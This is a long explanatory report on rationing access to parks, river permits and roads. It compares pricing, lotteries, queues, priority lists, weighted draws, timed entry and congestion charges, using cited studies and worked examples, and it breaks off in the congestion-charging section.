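If the site holds a free lottery and all 4,000 enter, it admits 500 from each group. The groups value a visit at €10 and €15 on average, so the visits are worth €12,500 in total. The lottery divides the places evenly between the groups but loses nearly half the possible value, because it admits people who hardly care about going. In practice the loss would be smaller, because someone who values a visit at 50 cents won't travel there even for free.

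A compromise would be to sell 500 places and draw lots for the rest. At €22.50, 500 people would buy, all of them higher-income. The other 3,500 people would each have a one-in-seven chance, and the final mix would be about 286 lower-income and 714 higher-income visitors, with visits worth about €18,400 in total. This assumes that buyers ignore the draw. A person who values the visit at €24 gains €1.50 by buying, but a one-in-seven chance of a free place is worth about €3.40 to them, so they would do better to wait for the draw. To sell 500 places to people who think ahead, the operator would have to cut the price to about €19.30, which would admit the same people but earn the site less.

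| Rule | Lower-income visitors | Higher-income visitors | Value of the visits | What visitors give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, €18 | 200 | 800 | €23,000 | €18,000 in money |
| Free lottery | 500 | 500 | €12,500 | nothing |
| 500 sold at €22.50, 500 drawn | 286 | 714 | €18,400 | €11,250 in money |
| Two prices, €15 and €22.50 | 500 | 500 | €21,900 | €18,750 in money |
| Queue of 77 minutes | 714 | 286 | €19,700 | €16,500 worth of time |

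All these totals measure value in euros, which already favours the rich. The most a person will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want to go. Suppose both groups want to visit equally, and their ranges differ only because €20 is as hard for the lower-income group to give up as €30 is for the higher-income group. Then a lower-income person who would pay €17 wants the visit as much as a higher-income person who would pay €25.50. At a price of €18, only the higher-income person gets in, and the euro total is €8.50 higher than if the lower-income person had gone instead.

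Even after correcting for this by counting each euro of a lower-income person's value as 1.5, the single price produces visits worth 24,900, compared with 15,000 for the lottery. A price still separates keen people from indifferent ones within each income group, which a lottery does not do. The lottery would overtake the single price only if a lower-income person's euro counted for nearly ten times as much as a higher-income person's.

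The correction does show that charging everybody the same price is wrong. Charging lower-income visitors €15 and the others €22.50 admits 500 of each, as the lottery does, and loses only about 5 percent of the euro total. But the operator then has to check incomes, which costs money and puts off some of the people the discount is for. Whether a charge is affordable is a separate question from whether it divides places fairly, and the evidence from road tolls bears on both.

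The last column of the table helps explain why visitors dislike prices more than economists do. At the single price, the people who get in are better off by €5,000 in total after paying €18,000, while the lottery's winners pay nothing and are better off by €12,500. A price is therefore better for the public only if the public gets the money back in some form. If the site divided the €18,000 equally among all 4,000 people, each would receive €4.50. Someone who values the visit at €10 would then get €4.50 for certain instead of a lottery ticket worth €2.50 to them. Someone who values it at €30 would gain €16.50, including the €4.50, instead of an average of €7.50 in the lottery. The best argument for charging is that, with the money shared out this way, nobody in the example does worse on average than in the lottery.

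There are good objections to the argument for a refund. Operators rarely hand the money back, and if they did, people with no wish to visit would sign up for the payment. A refund also would not change who gets in, and four in five visitors would still be from the better-off half. Anyone who thinks a public park should bring people of different incomes together will not accept €4.50 as a substitute. Souche and Raux also cite research in which local people saw payments for accepting an unwelcome facility as bribes. Their own respondents still overwhelmingly approved of compensation, which for the crowded train meant a cheaper ticket for travellers who left earlier or later. The closest equivalent at a park would be a discount on quiet days, which is easier to run than a cash refund.

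### The case for a queue, and what it costs

Waiting in line looks fair because everybody has the same 24 hours in a day. It also needs no application form, income check or software, and anyone present can see whether someone has jumped ahead.

The time visitors spend queuing benefits nobody. Suppose, in the example, that an hour is worth €10 to a lower-income person and €20 to a higher-income one. The queue grows until the wait is about 77 minutes, when only 1,000 people are willing to stand in it. It admits 714 lower-income and 286 higher-income people, close to the reverse of the split under a price. But the waiting uses up about €16,500 worth of time, and the visits are worth only about €3,200 more than that time. With a price of €18, visitors pay a similar sum, but the site can spend it on toilets and paths.

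Queues favour people on lower incomes only if their time is assumed to be worth less per hour. A cleaner who would miss a paid shift or have to hire a babysitter may lose more from a 77-minute wait than a salaried worker with a flexible afternoon. Souche and Raux cite Yoram Barzel's 1974 analysis, which also concluded that rationing by waiting can be wasteful and does not reliably help the poor. Online, the wait shrinks to a few seconds when bookings open, which wastes less time but favours people with fast connections and free mornings, who may also be better paid.

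A queue works best where the wait is short and people normally get in by arriving early, as at a small beach car park. It is less suitable for a viewpoint that draws visitors from another continent, because they may have spent thousands of euros before joining the line.

### The case for a lottery: equal claims, equal chances

The philosopher John Broome gave the most influential argument for lotteries in 1990. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) sets it out and builds on it. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that they get it, for instance because of need or merit. A claim is different from a benefit. If two patients are alike in every relevant way and there is one kidney, giving it to either produces the same benefit, so comparing benefits can't settle who should get it.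 But the patient who goes without still had a claim, and simply picking the other one ignores it. A fair draw gives both patients a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

Broome then extends the argument to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be odd for a slightly weaker claim to get no chance. So he proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better odds but weaker ones still have a chance. If three applicants had claims measuring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their chances of getting a single place would be 60, 30 and 10 percent.

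The best-known objection to weighted lotteries comes from the philosopher Brad Hooker. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, a weighted lottery will sometimes give the medicine to the second patient, which Hooker thinks would be very unfair. The objection is strong for medicine but matters less for a park, where few applicants have anything like a life at stake.

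Parks raise a different question of whether wanting to visit more gives a person a stronger claim to entry. In the economist's example, a keen visitor has more at stake than an indifferent one, which supports rules that give keen visitors priority. But if people have a claim to a public place because it belongs to all of them, a keen visitor's claim is no stronger than a mildly curious one's, and everyone who applies should have the same chance. None of the surveys above distinguishes between these views, so an agency has to choose between them.

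A lottery can take some account of how much people want something without charging them. *Who Cares More?* (Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv, 2021) studies goods that everyone ranks in the same order but some people want more strongly than others. It shows that when only the individuals know how much they care, the best rule always gives some people a gamble between a better and a worse good. A park could offer a choice between a guaranteed place on a Tuesday in November and a one-in-two chance of a Saturday in August. Someone who values the Saturday at 40 and the Tuesday at 10 will gamble, since half of 40 is more than 10. Someone who values them at 15 and 10 will take the Tuesday. The choice reveals how much people want the Saturday, as an auction would, but their income influences it much less.

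The main practical argument against lotteries is still that the public doubts them, and those doubts seem to concern draws that give everyone equal chances. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions*, studied where to put nuclear waste and found that people accept a lottery only among efficient sites. *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (2025) surveyed 301 people over three years about a choice between two patients of different ages. Only 17 percent favoured equal chances, while 63 percent favoured the younger patient and 20 percent the older. The study interprets this as support for lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim, but it is also evidence that people disagree about whether the weights should favour younger or older patients.

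### The case for a priority list, and who writes it

Priority had the strongest support of the four rules in Lyon, and it has the clearest moral case, because some people need a place more than others. Its weakness is that somebody must decide what counts as need. When dialysis was scarce in the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose the patients, and Das recalls that it relied heavily on their economic status, and therefore on its members' own values.

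Asking the public to set the criteria does not settle what they should be. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021), 747 people, mostly in the United States, chose repeatedly between two imaginary people who differed in traits such as age, job, upbringing and health. Respondents thought it fair to consider a poor upbringing when allocating affordable housing but not a COVID drug. They favoured older people for palliative care and younger people for life-saving treatment. Democrats gave more weight to upbringing than Republicans did, and also favoured fellow Democrats. Almost everyone ignored race when the profile stated it, but the researchers found that racial bias entered indirectly through criminal history. An operator that trained a scoring system on such answers would get different weights depending on the service and on who answered.

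A priority list can also lead applicants to misreport their circumstances. Das notes reports from homelessness services in Los Angeles of people doing this to get a better score. Checking claims afterwards can discourage it, but a park that gave priority to carers or people without gardens would need a way to verify that applicants qualified.

### Why a score should leave something to chance

A machine-learning score turns a priority list into a ranking of every applicant, separating people whose scores differ only slightly. With 4,000 applicants and 1,000 places, a conventional system admits the top 1,000 and turns away number 1,001. Jain and colleagues argue that this is often unfair, for two independent reasons.

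A strict cutoff on a priority list has two problems. The first, which follows from Broome's argument, is that if there are 1,000 places, applicant 1,001 has a claim almost as strong as applicant 1,000's but gets no chance at all. The second is that the ranking near the cutoff is mostly guesswork. Different models with the same overall accuracy put different people above it, and applicants often look the same in the data. In a standard US census dataset that researchers use to predict income, 95 percent of people have the same recorded features as someone in the high-income class and someone in the low-income class.

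Their remedy uses a lottery only for the unclear cases. In the version closest to this example, the system admits the top 500 people and draws lots for the other 500 places among the next 1,000, with better odds for higher scores. Hooker's objection is much weaker here, because people with very strong claims are certain of a place and people with very weak ones do not enter the draw.

Jain and colleagues used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people to test how much accuracy this kind of lottery loses. They assumed that a quarter of these people could get help and that it should go to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of the people the models scored highest, about 63 percent stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44 percent of the whole population. Drawing lots near the line as just described cut this success rate by only 0.8 percent.

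They also tried using differences between versions of a model to decide who should enter the draw. They trained 11 versions of each model on different halves of the data, gave places outright to people whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter, and drew lots among the rest, with better odds for people whom more versions had ranked there. For one type of model, this allocated 32 percent of the places by chance and lowered the success rate from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. For a cruder type, whose versions differed more, it allocated 74 percent by chance and lowered the rate by 1.4 points. The experiment covers one kind of benefit in one country, and the drop would be larger wherever scores predict well. But a park's score would have to predict something vague, such as who will gain most from a visit, and would probably do worse than the Swiss models.

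The argument for a lottery is stronger when many operators use the same score. Suppose the same people apply to ten parks, each park has room for a quarter of them, and all ten use the same ranking software. Someone who scores just below the cutoff is rejected by all ten. If each park held its own draw instead, only about 6 percent of applicants would be rejected by all ten. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two decision-makers, randomization that gave up about 2 percent of the expected benefit cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 percent.

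A visitor who loses to someone with a lower score will want to know why, and "the computer drew lots" may sound like an excuse. The operator would have to announce the draw beforehand. There are precedents for combining the two rules. During the pandemic some places, notably in the United States, ran vaccine lotteries within priority groups, according to Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*

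### When very few people get a place

Priority rules treat groups most unequally when places are scarcest, even if the rules never mention the groups that lose out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking, which serves everyone in one category before starting on the next, with a weighted system, which gives each category a fixed share of the places.

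Suppose a city opens a cooled garden during a heatwave, with 200 places for 4,000 applicants, and gives priority to families with children. Two districts send 2,000 applicants each. Families account for 1,200 of the applicants from the first district and 400 from the second. Under a strict ranking, all 200 places go to families, so the first district gets 150 and the second gets 50. Applicants from the first district are three times as likely to get in, although the rule treats the two districts identically. If the city gives 70 percent of the places to families and 30 percent to everyone else, the split is 125 to 75. An equal-odds lottery would give each district 100.

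With 3,000 places, every family would get in under the strict ranking, leaving 1,400 places for other people. About 83 percent of the first district and 67 percent of the second would get in, so people in the first district would have about one and a quarter times the second's chance, down from three times.

Moon and Guha found a milder version of this pattern in October 2024 shelter records from a large North American city. They assumed that permanent housing was available for 5 percent of the shelter population, a share they call realistic for that city, and that families had priority over single adults. Refugee claimants, who were more often in families, would have had a 5.5 percent chance of housing, against 4.4 percent for other people, a relative advantage of 26 percent. Reserving 70 percent of the places for families and 30 percent for single adults, a split the researchers chose arbitrarily,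 halved that advantage to 13 percent.

Whether that counts as a stark disparity depends on the measure. An official may think a gap of 1.1 percentage points is trivial, while a person in the shelter sees that another group's chances are a quarter better. In the garden example the two measures move in opposite directions. As places become plentiful, the gap grows from 5 to 17 percentage points while the ratio shrinks. An operator that publishes only the percentage-point gap will therefore make its system look fairest when places are most scarce. Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to what applicants experience.

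The weighted system also has a drawback, since some single adults get housing ahead of families who may need it more. Moon and Guha accept that where some people's needs are acute, refusing to prioritise may be ethically or politically impossible. A cooled garden in a heatwave may be such a case, at least for people with heart disease. On an ordinary summer Saturday, it is hard to see what a ranking of all 4,000 applicants would measure, so a city could reserve a few places for visitors with reduced mobility and draw lots for the rest.

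## Running permit lotteries and reservations in parks

An agency that uses a lottery still has to decide who may enter, what an entry costs, and what happens to the places that winners don't take. In the United States, agencies carry out many of these decisions through Recreation.gov, which Booz Allen Hamilton runs for the government and which takes bookings for 14 federal agencies. The site's river permits are unusually informative because agencies offer the same trips in two ways, first by lottery and then online, first come, first served.

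### From application to launch

Nine rivers on Recreation.gov work this way, including Desolation Canyon in Utah and the Middle Fork of the Salmon in Idaho. The economist Hughes (2026) describes the steps in *Online Reservation Systems, Buying Frenzies and Equitable Access to Public Lands*.

1. Between 1 December and 31 January, the leader of a trip picks a river and a start date and pays an entry fee of $6 to $16. Each person may enter once per river per season.
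2. After the deadline, the software puts the applications in random order. It picks one at random for first place, then one of the rest for second place, and so on, which makes every order equally likely. Nobody can predict its random numbers from earlier ones.
3. Winners hear within days and have a short period in which to accept. For the Green and Yampa rivers in Dinosaur National Monument, that period in 2020 ran from 16 February to 1 March.
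4. On a date announced well in advance, at 8 a.m. Mountain Time, Recreation.gov puts the unclaimed permits on sale to whoever books first.
5. Before the trip starts, staff check the leader's identity, so winners can't sell their permits.

For the 2020 season, about 8,000 people entered the Dinosaur lottery for about 300 permits, so each had a chance of just under 4 percent. On 6 March, more than 2,000 people visited the web page for leftover permits, and 24 of them got one. The page was loaded over 76,000 times that day, compared with about 2,000 on a normal day, because people kept refreshing it, hoping to catch a permit as it appeared.

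### What the online rush does to the result

Hughes used this sequence to compare people who won a permit in the draw with those who got one in the rush during the 2019 and 2020 seasons. Recreation.gov does not record income, so Hughes used the median household income of each person's zip code.

Leftover trips may differ from the rest, perhaps because the unclaimed dates are cold or inconvenient and appeal to different people. Hughes addressed this with two comparisons. The first covered all the permits and adjusted for the river, the week and the day of the week. Successful rush buyers came from zip codes with median incomes $3,027 (about 4 percent) higher than those of lottery winners. The second, stricter comparison kept only trips with permits issued by both methods, such as a Desolation Canyon launch on 3 July with one permit from the draw and two from the rush. This halved the number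 of permits and gave a gap of $2,856. The margin of error on that figure is wide, from roughly $200 to $5,500, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Rush buyers also came from places with slightly more college graduates.

The income gap was larger where the website was busier. Each additional 10,000 page views on the day of the sale was associated with a gap about $1,400 larger, or about $1,000 larger if Dinosaur, the busiest site, is excluded. One possible explanation is that sales open on a set morning, often a working day, when a person with a desk job can refresh a page more easily than someone driving a delivery van. The evidence for this is thin. The gap was about $1,000 smaller for weekend sales, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

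Hughes also estimated what would happen if the agencies used only one method. Hughes first used the lottery entries to value each trip. If people keep entering for a June date with a 1 in 50 chance when they could have a 1 in 10 chance in April, the June trip must be worth about five times as much to them. Hughes converted these ratios into dollars using prices for commercially guided trips, then divided lottery entrants into four equal groups by the income of their zip code and estimated each group's chances in a rush.

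A pure lottery would divide the value nearly evenly, with about $10.5 million a year going to each of three groups and $9.7 million to the second-poorest. Under a pure rush, the poorest group would get $9.9 million and the richest $12.4 million, or 25 percent more. The gap remains when guided-trip prices are left out, with the richest group getting 29 percent of the value and the poorest 20 percent. The result varies by river, however. On the Salt River the richest and poorest groups did about equally well, and on the Middle Fork of the Salmon the poorest group got substantially more than the richest.

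Zip codes are a crude measure of income, because a well-paid engineer and a school cleaner can live in the same one. People also choose whether to join the rush, and those who do may be the ones who can leave their summer plans open until March. Several checks count against this explanation. People who entered the lottery late in the window were no richer than those who entered early. On the John Day River in Oregon, which sold half its permits in March 2021 and half in May, the later buyers were no richer either. Hughes argues that if poorer people stay away because the rush isn't worth it to them, that is part of the rush's effect. This is right for a manager choosing between the two methods, who cares who ends up on the river. The reason they stay away matters more to a manager trying to repair a booking system, because a faster server would not help people who are at work at 8 a.m.

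Hughes expects that the 25 percent gap would be larger if every permit went on sale in a rush, since more people would join it. Dinosaur's numbers give some reason to doubt this. The 2020 sale drew more than 80 people per permit. If 8,000 people competed for all 300 permits, there would be about 27 per permit, so each person would have a better chance even though the website would be busier.

Even with a lottery, the river's visitors are not representative of the country. Permit holders of both kinds lived in richer areas than the average American, as one would expect, since rafting trips require equipment and time off.

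### Which rules visitors accept

Visitors do not consistently prefer the rule that treats people of different incomes most equally. In the research that Phillips and colleagues reviewed, people cared about their own chances of getting in as well as fairness, and those chances seem to explain much of the difference in preferences between groups. Locals and younger people with flexible schedules favour first come, first served. Among boaters in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, ratings of their own chances under that rule depended on how far away they lived. Boaters who could arrange a trip at short notice thought a lottery favoured them.

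People also seem to accept lotteries more readily where they are used to them. Private boaters on the Middle Fork of the Salmon preferred a lottery, and so did people it had turned down. Goose hunters in Vermont also preferred one, and fewer than 7 percent thought first come, first served was appropriate. Wilderness hikers surveyed in five states in the 1970s ranked lotteries at or near the bottom. Phillips and colleagues conclude that lotteries are accepted mostly in activities that have long used them, especially rafting, and that acceptance fades as the chance of winning approaches zero. Raising the price was unpopular in nearly every group.

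Reservations do well in surveys. Rice, Taff and colleagues (2024) questioned visitors at the Grand Canyon's viewpoints and its Mather Campground in 2023 for *Explorations of preferred and maximum booking windows among U.S. national park campers*. Advance reservation had the most support, followed by a mixture of booking dates and then a mixture of methods. But everyone they asked was already in the park, so the survey missed people who stayed away because they had tried to book and failed, or because they never plan far enough ahead to try. The same survey found that people in higher-income households could book further ahead, which fits the older finding that richer, better-educated and more urban visitors are more likely to use reservations.

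### Weighting the draw towards past losers

In a 2023 survey of river users that Phillips and colleagues cite, the overwhelming favourite was a lottery weighted by the number of failed attempts. Only 10 percent preferred equal odds for everyone.

Dinosaur's odds show the appeal of taking past draws into account. A person who enters every year with a 3.75 percent chance of winning has a 68 percent chance of losing ten times in a row. An equal draw is fair each year, but over time some people get to run the river twice while others never do.

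Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and each gets one ticket plus one more for every past loss. If 500 are new, 300 have lost once and 200 have lost twice, their chances are about 6, 12 and 17 percent, where an equal draw would give everybody 10 percent. This raises past losers' chances by lowering those of newcomers, who include young people and anyone who has just moved to the area or taken up the sport. People also have a reason to enter in years when they don't want to go, just to collect tickets, which lowers everyone else's chances. Boaters who answer a survey on permits have probably lost some lotteries, so they would benefit from the rule they like best.

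A weighted draw needs a reliable record of who has lost. One western state that weights its big-game hunting draws gives each hunter a unique identity number, which tracks past results and prevents anyone from entering twice. An agency must also decide what earns a ticket. Some systems sell extra points as well as awarding them for losses, so applicants' odds depend partly on what they pay.

The federal government may soon adopt some version of this. Cohen (2026), in *Trump administration eyes changes to river permit lotteries*, reported on 3 December that an executive order calls for reforming the Forest Service's lotteries to favour US citizens and people who have applied before without success. Anyone can improve their chances by applying again, but foreign visitors can't gain the preference for citizens that way, so that preference is a priority rule that needs its own justification.

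### Applying as a group

Few people want to go rafting alone, which causes problems in a lottery designed for individuals. Arnosti and Bonet (2022), in *Lotteries for Shared Experiences*, studied draws in which each person needs enough tickets for the whole party. Permits to climb Half Dome in Yosemite are an example, since each applicant may request up to six.

In a common lottery design, each member of a party can apply for enough permits for the whole party. If all four members of a party apply for four permits each, the party has four chances of winning, while a solo hiker has one. If two of them win, the party holds four more permits than it needs. Arnosti and Bonet prove that in the worst case this design can be as unfair and as wasteful as a lottery can be, even when nobody asks for more permits than their party needs. The design also does nothing to discourage people from asking for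 too many. One of the two researchers received an email from a trip organiser recommending a request for six because "you might as well win big".

One remedy is to make applicants name their companions and draw whole groups, as New York City does for affordable housing. This works well, but it requires more of applicants, most of whom will lose, and staff have to check the names at the gate. The other remedy keeps the simple form but makes a person's chance of being drawn next inversely proportional to the number of permits they request. Each member of the party of four then has a quarter of the solo hiker's chance, so the party as a whole has the same chance as the solo hiker. An applicant who needs four permits but asks for six cuts their odds by a third.

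Arnosti and Bonet calculated how far each remedy can fall short. In their analysis, κ is the size of the largest group as a share of all tickets, and α is the number of tickets divided by the number of people who want one. They measure efficiency as the share of tickets held by people whose whole group can go, and fairness as the ratio of the lowest chance of success to the highest.

| Draw | Efficiency, at least | Fairness, at least | With 300 permits, 3,000 people and groups of up to six |
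|---|---|---|---|
| Each person applies, equal odds | 0 | 0 | no guarantee |
| Whole groups, named in advance | 1 − κ | 1 − 2κ | 98% and 96% |
| Each person applies, odds fall with the size of the request | 1 − κ − α/2 | 1 − 2κ − α/2 | 93% and 91% |

When demand far exceeds supply, as it usually does at a famous trail, α is close to zero and the simple form does almost as well as naming everybody. All of this assumes that nobody applies twice under different email addresses, so the agency has to prevent that first.

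River lotteries limit each person to one entry per river, but eight friends can each enter as a trip leader. If two of them win, one permit may go unclaimed and end up in the March rush for leftover permits.

### Booking dates, local shares and no-shows

Opening all bookings on a single date suits people who know their summer plans in winter. Phillips and colleagues recommend a mixture of opening dates. Colorado National Monument adopted this approach for its campsites in 2024, releasing some six months ahead, some two weeks ahead and some on the day. People without an internet connection can book by phone. This helps people who can't plan far ahead, but the same-day sites are released at 8 a.m., which creates another rush if demand is high and excludes people who can't be online then. Agencies could help both groups by holding several lotteries. The guidebook suggests allocating half the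 permits by lottery six months before the season and half four weeks before it.

Permits set aside for people who apply in person mostly go to locals. When the Grand Canyon issued Inner Canyon hiking permits first come, first served in the 1970s, 74 percent went to people from the surrounding states. Favoring locals can be the purpose of the rule, as it was for the Bureau of Land Management office that holds back some river permits for walk-in applicants. Walk-in permits also need no computer and produce few no-shows. But the office must staff a counter, and someone who flies in from another country could go home without seeing the river.

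A geofenced lottery is a digital version of the same idea. The website or app accepts entries only from people within a set area around the site. The bureau uses one for the Wave, a sandstone formation on the border of Arizona and Utah. Anybody can qualify by going to the area, so the rule is easier to defend than the residents-only rule that a court struck down in Greenwich, Connecticut. However, people planning a holiday can't count on getting a permit.

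No-shows waste places that other people wanted. Managers told Phillips and colleagues that Recreation.gov often gave visitors little reason to cancel, made it hard to penalise people who failed to come, and did not always stop them from booking several permits for the same dates. A refund for early cancellation would give people a reason to free the place, and so would a penalty for not turning up. But a $50 penalty worries a low-income family much more than a rich one and might deter the poorer family from booking at all. Limiting how many lotteries a person can enter at once avoids that problem but makes it harder to get any permit in a given summer.

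How early people need to cancel depends on the trip. If a campsite becomes free on Thursday, someone can still book it for Friday. Hughes notes that a week on a remote river takes so much organising that permits cancelled late would probably go unused, which is why the river lotteries make winners confirm in winter.

Agencies can publish the odds at almost no cost. The western state's hunting agency displays the previous year's lottery results on its application page, so hunters can see where they have almost no chance. This should spread people out, because some will accept a less popular date for a much better chance. But last year's odds can mislead if everyone responds by switching to the same quiet week. Since lotteries lose support when the chances are tiny, an agency that publishes odds of 1 percent should also expect complaints, though these would at least be about the real odds.

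### Fees, undisclosed odds and the Recreation.gov contractor

In National Parks Traveler's *Another U.S. Senator Has Questions About Recreation.Gov, Pushes For Investigation* (2024), Recreation.gov users complain about paying for lottery applications that fail. One reader reported entering a Yosemite lottery 14 times at $10 each without success, and objected that the money went to the contractor, Booz Allen, and did nothing for the park. Another estimated that Booz Allen collected about 15 times as much from applications for one famous trail as the park collected from permits. These are readers' own figures, which nobody has audited.

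The arithmetic supports the complaint, though. When most people who pay to enter lose, the entry fees can easily exceed what the agency charges for the permits. Even at the lowest river fee of $6, the 8,000 entries for Dinosaur would bring in $48,000, or $160 for every permit awarded. A contractor that keeps part of each entry fee earns more when more people enter, so it has little reason to show applicants that their chances are poor.

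Visitors can look up exactly how Recreation.gov shuffles the applications, but they often can't find out how many other people have applied. Hughes counted the entries from transaction records that the government publishes, so researchers can work out last year's odds, but applicants don't see them before paying $10.

The contract is harder to examine. A redacted copy from the U.S. Forest Service (2023) bases invoices on prices that Booz Allen submitted in March 2016. Booz Allen's *Reinventing the Recreation.gov Customer Experience* stresses that the company built the site at no upfront cost to the government. That helps agencies with little money, but the company recovers the cost through later payments. Seven outdoor enthusiasts sued the company in 2023 over what they called junk fees, then dropped the case that September and cannot refile it. National Parks Traveler could not establish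 why they dropped it, although Booz Allen had asked the court to seal some of the contract records. Republican senators Chuck Grassley and John Barrasso wrote to the agencies about the contract. They said that the agencies left six of their eight questions unanswered and did not dispute reports of $140 million in invoices.

In June 2024 Senator Alex Padilla of California introduced a bill calling for a study of who uses reservation systems, how agencies and contractors divide the fees, and how sites could show users their odds. The study's most important question may be whether successful applicants are richer and whiter than others, and Hughes has partly answered that question for rivers.

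Recreation.gov also limits what park managers can do. Several told Phillips and colleagues that moving to the national platform meant giving up local rules they had wanted to keep. The next contract could change this. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Recreation One Stop Support Services* (2026), the current contract ends on 30 September 2028, and in April the service asked companies to comment on drafts for its successor, including sample business rules. The agencies could use those rules to require displayed odds, penalties for no-shows or draws that treat groups fairly. RV Travel's *Are your Recreation.gov bookings at risk?* explains that the Treasury Department's cancellation of Booz Allen contracts over the company's handling of tax data did not affect the site, because the Forest Service manages the Recreation.gov contract separately.

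### Timed entry in 2026

Most park visitors never enter a lottery and are more likely to encounter timed entry, which requires them to reserve an arrival time. *The Fight Over Yosemite National Park's Timed-Entry System Reaches New Phase* (Andino, 2026) describes how drivers at Yosemite booked a two-hour arrival slot online for a non-refundable $2 and could then stay as long as they liked.

Because visitors have no set time to leave, the system controls arrivals directly but the number of people inside only indirectly. If a park admits 500 cars an hour and the average car stays for four hours, about 2,000 cars will be inside once arrivals and departures balance. If the average stay rises to six hours, about 3,000 cars will be inside with the same number of reservations.

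National Geographic's *How to plan an epic summer trip to a national park* lists five national parks that had recently required timed entry and reports that all but one dropped the requirement in 2026.

| Park | Entry in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yosemite (California) | Dropped timed entry |
| Arches (Utah) | Dropped timed entry, but kept reservations for its campground and for hikes in the Fiery Furnace, a maze of rock |
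| Glacier (Montana) | Dropped timed entry and introduced a new shuttle system |
| Mount Rainier (Washington) | Dropped timed entry |
| Rocky Mountain (Colorado) | Kept timed entry |
| Carlsbad Caverns (New Mexico) and Haleakalā (Hawaii) | Require timed tickets |

Rocky Mountain National Park requires drivers to have a reservation to enter between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., but not earlier or later (*Rocky Mountain National Park Timed Entry*). FOX Weather's *These popular national parks announce plans for 2026 visitor reservations* (2026) also lists parks in New Mexico and Hawaii with reservation plans for 2026. Many state parks are introducing advance reservations too, according to Andino (2026) in *Controversial Reservation Systems Come to State Parks Across the Nation*.

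Parks that dropped timed entry still ration their space. The National Park Service's *Arches National Park Lifts Entry Reservation Requirement for 2026* (2026) advises visitors to arrive early and warns that staff may temporarily close areas where parking is full. This is a queue that favours people who are staying nearby and can get up at dawn. Andino (2026) reports in *Glacier National Park Got Rid of Timed Entry* that Glacier's replacement for timed entry has caused widespread discontent.

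Senator Mike Lee of Utah argues that seeing a park should not take months of planning in the Senate Energy Committee's release *Lee Applauds Decision to End Timed-Entry Reservations at Arches National Park*. The release reports that visitor spending in the surrounding county fell by 12.4 percent in the first year of reservations and then by a further 6.5 percent. A loss of that size matters to a small town, but timed entry began just as travel was changing after the pandemic. We would need a comparison with similar parks that had no reservations to tell how much of the fall was due to timed entry.

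The National Parks Conservation Association's *Interior Cancels Successful Reservation Systems at Arches and Yosemite* (2026) condemned the cancellations as a "free-for-all approach". A park can require reservations and still draw many visitors. Yosemite had more than 4.1 million in 2024, its fifth-highest total, although it required reservations for part of the year, according to a letter to the Interior Department from California's two senators (Padilla and Schiff, 2026).

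The senators' other main figure is weaker. They wrote that visits in March 2026 were 45 percent higher than a year before, but by their own account the reservation system ran in summer. March visitors didn't need a reservation in 2025 either, so ending the system can't have let more of them in. The senators have a stronger case when they question the reasons for the decision. The Park Service cited a "comprehensive evaluation" when it cancelled the system, and they asked to see it. If the evaluation was sound, publishing it would have been an easy way to defend the change.

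Reports on summer crowding at Yosemite disagree. In July, ABC30's *Yosemite National Park seeing concerns of dangerous overcrowding as reservation system dropped* (2026) described hikers packed together on the Mist Trail, which climbs beside a waterfall. News Channel 3-12's *Keeping up appearances at the National Parks* (2026) reports that on 10 August the park announced that entrance waits were under 15 minutes most of the time and that parking was sufficient from Sunday to Friday. Both could be true, because cars can get through the gate quickly and still bring enough people to crowd the trail's wet steps. The park's claim about parking also left out Saturdays, when crowding is likely to be worst.

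Yosemite plans to use software to help with overcrowding. It is one of 20 parks sharing $10 million in grants from the National Park Foundation, and it will design a system that turns live data on traffic, parking and roads into automated messages for visitors, according to ABC30's *Yosemite National Park could use AI-powered parking to help with overcrowding* (2026). The system will inform drivers and leave the choice to them. If the car parks still fill up, spaces will go to whoever arrives first.

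## Charging drivers to enter a congested area

An area charge rations road space by price, the rationing method that people in fairness surveys like least. Even so, London and Stockholm have charged drivers for about two decades, and New York has done so since January 2025. Supporters are partly right that the public dislikes these charges before they start and accepts them afterwards, but the polling evidence is weaker than they suggest.

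A city draws a boundary around its busiest streets, cameras read the number plates of cars that enter, and the owners pay a charge. Some drivers decide the trip isn't worth the money and take a train, go at a cheaper hour or stay at home. The people who still drive get emptier streets in return.

### What the charges did to traffic

London began charging £5 a day in February 2003. Traffic in the centre fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent, according to the Acadia Center's *Congestion Pricing* (2026), a favourable account from an environmental group. Delays fell by about 30 percent in the first year, but by 2007 they were nearly back to their old level, although fewer cars were coming in. The city's transport authority blamed roadworks and the street space it had given to buses and pedestrians.

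Stockholm charges drivers each time they cross the boundary in either direction. Crossings fell by about a fifth and have stayed near that lower level.

New York charges most cars $9 once a day to enter its congestion zone between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends, and $2.25 at other times. Drivers responded to the timetable at once. Slides from the Transportation Research Board's webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026) show entries jumping just before 5 a.m. and again at 9 p.m., and the pattern persisted. Over the first year, the MTA (2026) counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone, a fall of 11 percent.

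It is less clear whether the toll made traffic faster. In taxi and app-car records, the average speed of trips entirely inside the zone rose from 8.45 miles per hour in 2024 to 8.50 in 2025, a gain of less than 1 percent. *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler, 2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that estimates the gain at 11 percent. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to different baselines. Some figures compare speeds before and after the toll, while a study using Google Maps data compares speeds under the toll with an estimate of what they would have been without it. If traffic would otherwise have slowed, a toll can have a large effect even though speeds barely change.

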